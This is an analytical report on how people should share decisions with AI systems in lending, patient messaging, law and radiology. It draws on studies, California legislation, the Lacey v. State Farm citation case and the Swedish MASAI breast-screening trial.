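Dividing the work this way is sensible, but it depends on people passing on what they know. The development team can find out that a short history lowered the score, but the officer can tell the applicant only if the team puts this on his screen. If she complains three weeks later, compliance staff can ask the developers to rerun the score, but the developers cannot reproduce the officer's thinking. The ICO tells organisations to keep documentation for audits, but none of the roles it lists is responsible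 for recording what the implementer relied on at the time.

The guidance also relies on software to supply part of the rationale, for example by ranking the factors that influenced a score. Buijsman gives reasons to doubt that current methods are good enough. In the studies he reviews, seeing such rankings did little or nothing to improve how well people relied on an AI system, and it didn't help them predict the system's outputs for new cases. An officer who cannot predict how the system would treat a longer credit history doesn't understand the score well enough to explain it.

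### The argument against making people check outputs

Buijsman thinks the problem starts with the officer's job, which is to accept or reject a score that already amounts to a decision. He is answering writers who think organisations may use an opaque AI system for important decisions as long as it is reliable enough. They care mainly about results, and a more accurate system should make fewer mistakes.

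Buijsman replies that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions when a person decides what to do with its output. He cites a study of 181 professional recruiters who assessed 44 job candidates with AI help. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

Buijsman also argues that organisations need to know the reasons for their decisions in order to correct mistakes. An applicant who sees her file at a bank can correct a wrong entry. If she accepts the facts but thinks the bank drew the wrong conclusion from them, she needs to know its reasoning to challenge it. He adds that people have a claim to reasons even when explaining does not improve the results, because they need reasons to plan their lives, put their own case and hold those with power over them to account. Publishing a system's purpose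 and error rates helps people object to the system as a whole, but it doesn't tell an applicant why the bank refused her.

Buijsman does not conclude that organisations should stop using opaque systems, since that would rule out most advanced AI. He thinks the essential requirement is that somebody can explain the final decision. Organisations should therefore avoid systems whose output has almost the same content as the decision, and give AI a different part of the work. He describes three examples:

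- A hospital system suggests which tests would reduce uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It does not recommend a diagnosis, so clinicians can explain theirs by referring to the test results.
- In breast-cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently. If either finds something suspicious, the patient has further tests.
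- A health insurer's system automatically pays claims that score above a threshold. Employees examine the rest without AI help and can give their own reasons for rejecting a claim.

The bank could copy the insurer by having its system approve applicants with high scores and send the others to officers who do not see the score. If an officer then refused a loan because the repayments were too high for the applicant's income, that would be the true reason, and the applicant could dispute the officer's figures.

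These designs reduce the problem but do not remove it. A patient may be called back after screening because only the AI found her scan suspicious. The hospital can tell her about its policy, but may be unable to say what in the scan led to that result. In the sepsis example, a clinician explaining a decision will not mention a useful test that the system failed to suggest. Buijsman's point that nobody needs to contest an approved insurance claim does not apply well to lending, because a borrower can be harmed by a loan that she cannot repay.

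### When people make up reasons afterwards

Buijsman's proposal relies on people being able to explain their own decisions, which they don't always do well. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right most often, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. The ethicist Alex London, one of the writers Buijsman answers, points out that doctors have often used treatments without understanding why they work, and therefore sees no reason to hold AI systems to a higher standard.

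Buijsman accepts that people explain themselves imperfectly. He replies that others can still judge whether the reasons support the decision, and that people would probably not bother to explain if it did not improve their decisions. The second point is a guess, since people may also explain to reassure others or protect themselves. The first is stronger, but it leaves part of the problem unsolved. The loan applicant can judge whether a low income is a good reason to refuse a loan, and she might well agree that it is, but she has no way of telling that the bank refused hers for a different reason.

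An organisation can make invented reasons less likely. The officer could write down his assessment before he sees the score, then note whether the score changed his mind. He might still be mistaken about his own motives, but he could not have shaped those first reasons to fit the score. The bank could also compare officers' stated reasons with their decisions. If they keep refusing people for low income while approving others with the same income and longer credit histories, the stated reason is probably incomplete.

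### When the more accurate system is opaque

London also argues that if a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to explain, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests. This argument is harder to answer. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results once misuse and uncorrected mistakes are counted, there is no results-based case against it.

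Some of Buijsman's evidence could support removing the person. In one study he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive with help from an AI system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, slightly less often than people working alone (55.5%), because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. Buijsman uses this to show that a system's accuracy may not carry over into people's decisions. But letting the system decide alone would have been the most accurate option in that study, so his case for keeping a person has to rest on correcting mistakes and on what people are owed.

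Explanations are more valuable the more often people can use them to correct mistakes. Suppose an opaque system wrongly refuses 40 out of 1,000 loan applicants, while a system that officers can explain wrongly refuses 60. If nobody can successfully challenge the opaque system's refusals, the explainable system leaves fewer people wrongly refused once more than 20 of its 60 mistakes are reversed. That is plausible if most mistakes come from incomplete credit files, because applicants can supply the missing records. It is less likely if the data are right but the system's assessment is wrong. The woman with the lung nodule could also correct a mistake caused by bad data. If her doctor says that she needs no further scan because she has never smoked, she can reply that she smoked for thirty years.

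Buijsman notes that studies have found no clear tendency for more explainable systems to be less accurate, so a bank should compare the available systems before assuming that it must give up accuracy to get explainability.

If the bank keeps its present arrangement, the officer can still truthfully tell the applicant that the system scored her below the bank's limit, that her short credit history was the main cause, and that he found no reason to make an exception. To do so, he needs a screen that shows him the cause, and he must have looked for a reason to make an exception.

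## Communicating AI results to the people they concern

A true reason may still be of little use to the person who hears it. If the loan officer tells the applicant that her short credit history lowered her score, the applicant also needs to know that she can ask for her file, have any errors corrected and apply again. The patient with the lung nodule has a similar problem. Her doctor has found her smoking history and changed "no follow-up" to a scan in 12 months, so the report is now correct, but it is still worded for other doctors.

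### What a correct result still lacks

Suppose the hospital sends the patient one line from the report: "Solid 5 mm nodule, right lower lobe, smooth margin; CT in 12 months." Everything in it is true. A better letter might read:

"Your scan showed a small spot on your right lung, about the size of a lentil. Most spots this small are harmless. Because you smoked for many years, we want to make sure yours isn't growing, so you need another scan next October. We will send you a date by September. If you haven't heard from us by then, or if anything in this letter is unclear, please call this number."

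The writer chose what matters to the patient and left out the smooth margin. She admitted that the hospital isn't certain, but left out the 5% average cancer rate because it covers nodules of every size. She tailored the message by mentioning the patient's smoking. She told the patient what to do and when, including what to do if the hospital forgets, and invited questions. A letter like this would have better served the veterans who assumed that no plan existed because nobody had mentioned one.

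AI-drafted replies to patients give some idea of how often software supplies these elements. Many clinics have a patient portal, a secure website where patients write to their doctors, and some portals now draft the doctor's reply. Lee (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, assessed 201 drafts from a pilot at a medical centre in Ohio. She and another physician looked for strengths and limitations in five areas of medical communication.

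| Area | Drafts with a strength | Drafts with a limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Building rapport | 43.3% | 17.4% |
| Setting out next steps | 36.3% | 19.4% |
| Delivering information | 21.4% | 44.3% |
| Gathering information | 21.4% | 29.9% |
| Responding to emotion | 4.5% | 8.5% |

A draft could have both a strength and a limitation in the same area. The physicians also recorded what was wrong with the information. The most common fault was that the reply did not address what the patient wanted to know, which occurred in 34 of the 56 non-clerical drafts where at least one physician saw a problem. Only 11 gave wrong information, so a reviewer who looked only for false statements would have passed many of the others.

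These figures are for GPT-3.5, an old system that saw little of each patient's record. Later systems can do better. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 messages. They preferred replies from two systems that the institution managed itself to drafts from Epic, a large supplier of medical-records software. The gap was widest for completeness and empathy and smaller for correctness. Clinicians still had occasional concerns about the medical recommendations.

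### Answering before asking

Sometimes the right reply to a patient is a question. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies to primary care patients. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while AI models with minimal instructions did so in 2%. The models gave a medical assessment much more often (89% of drafts, against 34% of clinicians' replies), and also a treatment plan (82% against 19%).

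The clinicians' figures may not reflect ordinary practice. For two of the three sets of messages, the researchers paid clinicians to write replies guided by a list of themes that included questions about symptoms. But the difference between the clinicians and the models is large, and the researchers narrowed it by training models on examples built around the same themes. This training raised the share of drafts with symptom questions to 29%.

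A Dartmouth news article about the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she felt constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that the medicine might require changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. The draft's fault was that it gave advice that depended on the answer before anyone had asked.

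### One click for two decisions

A clinician who presses "send" on an AI-drafted reply approves its medical content and delivers it to the patient at the same time. Biro and colleagues simulated this task with physicians in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained significant errors: one misspelt the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

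At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unchanged. Only one physician corrected all four errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* adds that participants missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, yet 75% agreed that the drafts were safe to use.

These figures imply that at least a fifth of the physicians edited each faulty draft but left the error in. A clinic that treated edits as proof of careful review would have been wrong about these physicians.

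The instruction may have contributed. A physician can "review and edit" a reply by shortening it or making it kinder, without asking whether the child needs to be in hospital tonight. The experiment can't show whether the wording mattered, because the researchers did not compare different instructions. And because all 20 physicians worked from drafts, it can't show how many of the same mistakes they would have made in their own replies. The researchers also suggest that the physicians' attention slipped because most of the drafts were fine.

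In an earlier simulation, published by Chen and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024, GPT-4 drafted replies to questions from 100 simulated cancer patients. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* reports that 58% of the drafts were safe and usable without edits, while 7.7% posed a safety risk if left unedited. The errors came more often from misjudging the patient's overall condition or the urgency of the situation than from wrong medical facts. When doctors edited the drafts, their replies remained similar in content to the drafts and differed from the replies doctors wrote unaided.

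The researchers took this as early evidence of anchoring, in which a starting point pulls later judgements towards it. But doctors may also have kept material because it was good. According to Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, the drafts gave patients more detailed educational information than doctors' own replies did. The similarity alone doesn't show whether a doctor deferred to a draft or agreed with it.

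### What editing costs

Seegmiller and colleagues estimated how much text a clinician would have to add to and delete from AI-drafted replies, but they did not measure time. Physicians may spend more time editing the drafts than they would need to write the replies themselves, as Dartmouth's article reports, but the study does not show this. The researchers trained models on most of their 146,000 conversations and evaluated the drafts on 700 messages, none of them in live use.

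Their measure works roughly as follows. Suppose a draft has ten sentences, the clinician wants to send five, and two of the draft's sentences match what she wants. She keeps 2/10 of the draft (its *precision*), and the draft supplies 2/5 of her reply (its *recall*). The score, called F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × (0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) ≈ 0.27

The best models in the study scored 0.25 and 0.26, which the researchers describe as a 25–26% reduction in clinicians' edits. The size of the reduction depends on the comparison. In the example, the clinician deletes eight sentences and writes three, 11 changes in total. If she had deleted the whole draft sentence by sentence and written her own reply, she would have made 15, so the draft saves her 27% of the changes. If she had started with a blank page, she would have written only five sentences. Deleting a sentence is quicker than writing one,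 but she has to read it first, so a draft that scores 0.27 could slow her down.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean a draft is bad, either. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored only 0.24. Much of the editing may reflect differences between clinicians that no general-purpose drafting tool could remove.

Studies that timed clinicians have found small savings or none. In a pilot with 162 clinicians, published by Garcia and colleagues in 2024, the average clinician used 20% of the AI drafts. Physician's Weekly reports that the time clinicians took to read or write messages did not change. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study that found drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, though reviewing and editing them might offset this. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging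 through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and finds inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

Even a measured time saving is hard to interpret. A clinician may finish 20 seconds sooner because the draft was good, or because she didn't open the patient's record. An organisation that rewards speed without recording what clinicians checked could encourage them to skip the record.

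### What "read and reviewed" requires

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must label each message as AI-generated and explain how to contact a human. Neither duty applies if the message is "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider".

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (2024) describes an April version of the bill that would have required even reviewed messages to carry a label saying that AI had generated them and a human had reviewed them. The committee wanted patients to be able to treat the instructions they received with "an appropriate degree of skepticism". By late June, legislators had replaced this label with an exemption for reviewed messages, according to the Medical Board of California's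 *Legislative Analysis* (2024).

The law defines neither "read" nor "reviewed". Since the law uses both words, reviewing presumably means more than reading, but it could mean judging the tone, asking whether the advice sounds right, or comparing the reply with the patient's record. The reviewer must hold a health-care licence or certificate, but doesn't have to know the patient, open the record or note what she checked. According to a LexBlog article, the exemption covers messages that a provider has "reviewed and approved", but the law doesn't mention approval.

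If "read and reviewed" is interpreted loosely, the physicians who sent Biro and colleagues' blood-clot draft unchanged had done both. A review that missed the mistake could therefore deprive a real patient in California of a label that might make her cautious and instructions for reaching a person who might catch the mistake.

The exemption gives clinics a reason to have a qualified person read each message, because reviewed messages don't need a label. If they did, patients might stop noticing the label, since it would appear on almost everything they received.

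The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of a newer bill, AB 1979, explains that physicians must also meet the standard of care, the skill and care that other reasonably careful physicians would use in similar circumstances. The law does not exempt physicians who use AI. A physician who overlooked signs of a blood clot could therefore face consequences even if she did not have to give the patient a label. But this standard is general and does not specify what she should check a draft against.

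An earlier version of AB 1979 came closer to describing the reviewer's task. It would have required clinics to ensure that a licensed professional "exercises independent professional judgment" when reviewing and approving a clinical decision based on AI output, according to the Board's May *Legislative Analysis* (2026). Clinical decisions included educating patients about their health problems. Under the July version, clinics would only have to take reasonable steps to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise such judgment. A physician rushing through her messages may have that ability without using it. Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* reports that lawmakers sent the bill to Governor Gavin Newsom and that it would take effect on 1 January 2027 if signed.

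### Whether communicating should be the human's main task

If people often miss errors in fluent drafts, a hospital might leave more of the checking to software and other specialists and have doctors concentrate on talking to patients. This would fit arrangements that divide the work between radiologists and AI systems. A conversation can also bring out facts missing from the file, such as a smoking history, and if the patient misunderstands, the doctor can notice and explain again.

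The need for warm, readable prose is a weaker reason to have people communicate AI results. One small study in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* compared ten replies by GPT-3.5 with ten by doctors. The 49 health professionals who rated them scored the AI's replies higher for empathy and readability and found no significant difference in accuracy. Asking a doctor to add sympathetic phrases to a draft that already has them would waste the doctor's time. GPT-3.5 was weaker at asking questions and identifying what the patient needed to know.

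A more serious objection is that someone who only communicates results has little to say when the patient asks, "Are you sure it's harmless?" If she hasn't looked at the scan or spoken to anyone who has, she can truthfully answer only that the system classified it as harmless. She may also be unable to give the reasons that the law requires for some decisions. Her involvement could still make an unchecked result seem more trustworthy.

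Patients' preferences should matter a lot here, but clinicians supplied the ratings in the studies by Lee, by Kaur and colleagues (the comparison of 20 replies) and by the radiation oncology researchers. Clinicians may be poor substitutes for patients because they disagree about what patients need. In Seegmiller and colleagues' study, clinicians showed almost no agreement on when to include a backup plan, such as whom to call if a symptom gets worse. Some thought these plans burden patients more than they help.

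Patients may also want to know whether their provider or AI wrote a message. Farouk and Soares (2024) say that patients do in *AB 3030 (Calderon)*, a letter on behalf of California's hospital and medical associations, but cite no survey. If they are right, the exemption for reviewed messages lets providers withhold information that patients want, although the two associations did not oppose the exemption.

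Preferring a reply doesn't show that a patient understood it. A patient might like a long, sympathetic reply without noticing that it leaves out when she should come back. A useful study would ask patients which reply they prefer, with and without a label, and then ask them what the reply means and what they will do next.

Until such evidence exists, it makes sense to give the clinician the parts of communication that need judgement and let the AI help with the wording. For the nodule letter, the doctor could write three short notes before she sees a draft: "scan in 12 months", "because she smoked" and "call if no date by September". The software would turn these into a letter, which she could check against her own decisions. She could then see at once if it had left out the scan.

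## How collaboration fails when the human's task is unclear

A doctor who notes her decisions before the AI drafts a letter knows which part of the work is hers. If the hospital only asks her to "review" the draft, she has to guess what her part is. Everyone may assume that somebody else is checking. The doctor may redo the AI's task and combine the two answers badly. She may approve drafts without a standard to judge them by, or take the blame for harm she could not have prevented.

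An unclear task could cause all four failures, but the evidence is uneven. In a Californian lawsuit, the people involved described the confusion under oath. Most of the other evidence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

### Everyone assumes that someone else checks

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a dispute over insurance cover, two law firms represented Jacquelyn Lacey. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as Special Master to handle disagreements over evidence. In April 2025 he asked both sides for a short brief on whether State Farm could withhold certain documents. Lacey's lawyers sent ten pages with 27 legal citations. According to Wilner's order (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025), about nine were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. Some of the other errors were only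 wrong page numbers, but several quotations were invented.

The trouble started when a partner at Ellis George, who was busy preparing for a trial, emailed an outline of the brief to two lawyers at the other firm, K&L Gates. He had researched it partly with three AI tools, CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google's Gemini. He didn't tell them he had used AI, and nobody asked. The table shows what each of the three lawyers did with the citations in the outline and what he assumed about the others, according to their sworn statements and a later submission by Ellis George.

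| Lawyer | What he did | What he assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Partner, Ellis George | Put the citations in his outline without checking them | Whoever drafted the brief would check them |
| Associate, K&L Gates | Used them in the draft, and checked only the cases he had found himself | Somebody had checked them before he received them |
| Partner, K&L Gates | Read the draft and commented on its request and its examples | Ellis George would check them before filing |

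All three lawyers thought somebody should check the citations, but nobody had settled who, which is direct evidence that the task was unclear. Each also had a reason to trust the others. The associate had once worked at Ellis George and knew its standards, and the K&L Gates partner had worked with the other partner for years. Adding experienced people to the team gave everyone another colleague to rely on.

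Rules about AI did not prevent the failure. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using AI tools without special training, and its lawyers on the case had no access to them. They still received the AI's mistakes in an email from another firm. The Ellis George partner knew the state bar's guidance on AI and his duty to double-check his sources. Neither the restriction nor the duty specified who on the team would look up the cases before the brief went out.

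Wilner could not find two items in the brief, a case and a quotation, and at about four o'clock on the day he received it he asked the lawyers to check both. Two hours later they sent a new version that dealt with those two errors but still contained about six others. The K&L Gates partner said it was obvious by then that "whatever cite check had been performed had issues", yet he had thought the problem was probably limited to what Wilner had found. An unclear task doesn't explain why the lawyers missed the other errors, because at that point anyone on the team could have seen that the whole brief needed checking.

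Wilner found the firms' conduct "tantamount to bad faith", which the lawyers had denied. He threw out their briefs, refused the request for documents and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. He admitted that the brief had at first persuaded, or at least intrigued, him, and that he discovered the problem only because he wanted to read the cases. If he hadn't tried to read them, the invented law might have ended up in a judicial order.

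### Doing the AI's task again

People can also fail by duplicating the AI's work. Suppose an AI system and a radiologist both judge whether 100 scans show a blood clot. The AI is right on 90 scans and the radiologist, working alone, is right on 80. If their mistakes are unrelated, they are both right on 72 scans and both wrong on 2. They disagree on the other 26, and the AI is right on 18 of those.

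The radiologist now has to decide whom to believe on the 26 scans where she and the AI disagree. If she always follows the AI, the pair gets 90 scans right, and her own reading adds nothing. If she can't tell who is right and sides with herself half the time, they get about 85 right, which is worse than the AI alone. If she chose correctly every time, they would get 98 right. To improve on the AI, she has to pick the right answer in more than 18 of the 26 disagreements, so she needs evidence about which of them is wrong.

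*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people without it, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. The losses came in tasks that involved deciding, such as classifying an image. Results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, though far fewer experiments tested these. Pairs also tended to outperform both members when the person alone was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI alone was better.

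The difference may arise because people deciding with AI help often answer a question the AI has already answered, while people creating something can divide the work, for instance by having the AI write a first draft and then revising it. But the averages don't show that unclear tasks caused the losses. Participants in experiments usually get explicit instructions, and many still did a poor job of combining their own answers with the AI's.

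Doctors showed a similar pattern in a randomised trial, where access to GPT-4 barely changed their scores even though GPT-4 alone did much better than they did. The trial, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), used written patient cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz ran an experiment on how 227 radiologists used AI predictions when examining chest X-rays. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) reports that the radiologists gave the predictions less weight than they deserved. Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as if it were unrelated to their own reading, although both came from the same image. They concluded that, unless radiologists can correct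 these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to a radiologist with AI help.

This experiment is poor evidence that an unclear task causes bad decisions, because the radiologists knew they had to estimate a probability. They still had to decide for themselves how much weight to give the AI's answer. A hospital that wants to use both the radiologist's reading and the AI's therefore has to provide a rule for combining them as well as a description of the task.

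### What agreement between radiologists and AI shows

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied the same relationship in ordinary hospital work. Their data cover 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read for suspected pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs), before and after a US health system introduced an AI tool. When the tool detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious area. Radiologists could accept or override it. For the typical radiologist, nearly all alerts arrived after she had opened the scan, so she and the AI were checking it for a clot at about the same time.

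On average, radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative readings and 84% of its positive ones. They overruled the AI about equally often in both directions, rejecting a clot it had reported in 1.7% of scans and reporting a clot it had missed in 1.6%. Because the AI flagged only about one scan in ten, a similar number of disagreements makes up a much larger share of its positive readings. These counts, from Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, suggest a simpler explanation for the gap than their own, which is that radiologists accept a negative reading more readily.

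In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the clots the AI reported. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the figure then roughly levelled off. They may have learned from experience that the alerts were usually right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully, which would be automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that either explanation fits, and that worries about liability may also have pushed radiologists to agree with the AI.

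Telling these explanations apart would require an independent answer for each scan, but the agreement rates only compare the radiologist with the AI. Some patients had a second scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had first reported a clot and the AI had not, both agreed in 54% of the later scans that there was none. The radiologists may still have been right the first time, because patients with a clot usually get blood-thinning drugs and the clot may have gone by the second scan.

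The study also doesn't show whether anyone's task was unclear. Its data come from medical records, the AI's supplier and national registers of doctors, which record what radiologists did but not what they thought the alert required of them. The results might well come from a department with no agreed way of handling alerts, or from one with good instructions whose radiologists gradually learned to trust an accurate tool.

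### Approving without a standard

The K&L Gates partner in the Lacey case reviewed the brief to see whether it asked for the right thing and gave suitable examples, and he suggested improvements. The other partner then confirmed that the revisions were appropriate. Both were looking at the quality of the argument, so the brief became more persuasive but its false citations remained. A colleague who heard only that two partners had approved the draft would probably have thought it safe to file.

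This is good evidence of what happens when "review" has no agreed standard, because the partner himself described what he had and hadn't looked at. The evidence from the physicians who sent patients faulty AI drafts unedited is weaker, because nobody compared their instruction with a more precise one.

Reviewers with no common standard are likely to differ in what they accept. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI reported, while others accepted nearly all of them. Years of experience did not clearly explain the difference.

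Some of that spread must be chance. While the tool was in use, the median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, and the AI flagged about 11% of scans, so she would have seen about seven flagged scans a year. If every radiologist rejected flags at the same underlying rate of 16%, about 30% of those with seven flags would still reject none in a given year, and about 9% would reject three or more. Results from radiologists who read many scans show the true differences better, and a hospital could learn more by asking several radiologists to judge the same scans.

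Similar rates of agreement can also hide different ways of working. The tool's software recorded how often each radiologist moved the mouse over the image behind an alert. The radiologists who did so least (for 8% of alerts) and those who did so most (for 45%) both agreed with 81% of the AI's positive readings. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group bypassed the alerts while the second examined them closely. If they are right, a manager who looked only at agreement would not notice that the two groups were doing different jobs. The suggestion is a guess, because a radiologist can study a scan thoroughly without moving the mouse over the image behind the alert.

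### Blame without the means to prevent harm

Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure, as the crumple zone of a car takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of its examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the operators believed it had closed because of a control room light that showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts of the accident stressed the operators' errors, although the operators had received wrong information from the control room about what they were supposed to control.

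The operators had a reasonably clear task, to keep the reactor safe, but lacked the information to do it. A moral crumple zone can therefore form around a well-defined role, but it is more likely to form around an unclear one. If a hospital never works out what the doctor should compare a draft CT report with, it has no reason to notice that she can't open patients' files. When the former smoker's nodule turns out to be cancer, her name is on the report that said "no follow-up". The pressure on her is worse if she also has to get reports out quickly.

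Lacey's lawyers are a less convincing example, because they could have looked up the cases, as Wilner did. The two at K&L Gates have the better excuse. Their co-counsel had not told them where the citations came from, which Wilner wrote put them "in harm's way". He still called their conduct "deeply troubling", since they could have checked and didn't. His order for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California made the firms pay but did not penalize any individual lawyer. Lacey herself suffered without having any control. Wilner accepted that she was not at fault, but she lost her request for the documents because of what her lawyers had done.

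Fear of blame can also change how people judge AI outputs. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses an alert leaves a record that the software found a clot and she overruled it. If she confirms a false alert, the patient may take unnecessary drugs, which is harmful but less likely to end in a lawsuit. This gives her a reason to accept doubtful alerts even when her own reading is better. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention liability only as one possible influence and did not test it, so nobody knows how much of the growing agreement it explains.

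### Giving the person and the AI different work

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the experiment with 227 radiologists, and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed a remedy in a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*. They argue for role separation, in which the AI and the radiologist do different parts of the work or handle different cases. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes their three models. The last column of the table applies each model to the CT case and lists an error that could still get through.

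| Model | What the AI does | What the radiologist does | An error that could get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | Prepares the background, for example from the patient's records | Interprets the scan | The summary leaves out the patient's smoking |
| Doctor first | Drafts the report and suggests follow-up | Reads the scan and decides what it shows | The draft joins a correct finding to the wrong follow-up |
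| Allocation by case | Handles some cases alone | Handles other cases alone, and some together with the AI | The AI clears a scan that shows a nodule |

Role separation removes the need to choose between two answers to the same question, but somebody still has to verify what the AI contributes. This is easiest in the doctor-first model, because the radiologist has already recorded her own finding and can compare the AI's draft with it and concentrate on the follow-up. In the AI-first model she starts from a summary that either she or somebody else has to check. Allocation by case carries the greatest risk for any single patient, because no person sees the scans that the AI handles alone.

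Rajpurkar and Topol don't want hospitals to choose one way of dividing work between doctors and AI for everything. RSNA gives the example of a trauma centre that lets the AI go first on chest X-rays overnight and has the doctor go first when it teaches trainees. This makes sense, but the night radiologist who arrives for a teaching session has to know that the order has changed. If she thinks the AI has already looked for urgent findings and it hasn't, the department has the same problem as the two law firms.

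Their case for separating the roles of doctor and AI rests on disappointing results from AI that assists radiologists, but assistance sometimes works. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 685 patients in which software marked suspicious spots during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. The doctor and the software searched the same images at the same time. This may have worked because a mark on the screen gives the doctor one obvious task, to look at that spot. If so, hospitals could sometimes get the same benefit by making the shared task more precise instead of separating the roles.

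### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The largest test of such an arrangement is MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national breast-screening programme. Normally two radiologists read every woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In the trial's AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer, and the score determined who would read it. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, set out the procedure:

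- One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could do this.
- Two radiologists read examinations with a score of 10, about a tenth of the total. The second could see the first one's assessment.
- Readers knew the risk score. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists read the images without the marks first and then with them.
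- Readers had instructions to call back women whose examinations were in the riskiest 1%, unless the alarm was obviously false.

These rules specify much of what the word "review" leaves unclear, including how many people look, when they see the AI's marks, and what they should do with its strongest warnings. In an analysis of the first 80,000 women, the AI group needed about 1.2 readings per woman, 44% fewer than the other group's roughly 2.1. In the full trial, radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and Sánchez notes that a larger share of the women they called back had cancer.

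Finding more cancers at screening is less useful if others go unnoticed. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI arrangement may therefore lead to anywhere from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so they could conclude that the AI arrangement was no worse than the old one by that standard, but not that it was better.

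Lund University, which ran the trial, puts this more strongly in its press release, *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The headline promises "fewer missed cancer cases", and the release reports 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. The counts are correct, but a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. In a statement quoted by AJMC, a managed-care journal, Jessie Gommers said that the results "potentially justify" using AI to relieve radiologists' workload. The trial gives firmer evidence that AI improves detection at screening, which caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, while correctly clearing 98.5% of healthy women in both.

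Detecting the extra cancers may not have helped every patient. In the early analysis, radiologists found 41 more cancers in the AI group, and 22 of these were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers would never have harmed the patient, who then undergoes unnecessary treatment. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

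MASAI only partly supports Rajpurkar and Topol. The AI assigned each examination to one reader or two, which resembles their third model, but a radiologist still read every mammogram and saw the AI's score and often its marks. This is closer to assistance with precise rules than to separate roles. The trial shows that a well-specified arrangement can work on a large scale, but not that it worked because it was well specified. It compared the whole package with reading without AI, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the software and how much from the instructions, and the radiologists in the comparison group also had a clear task.

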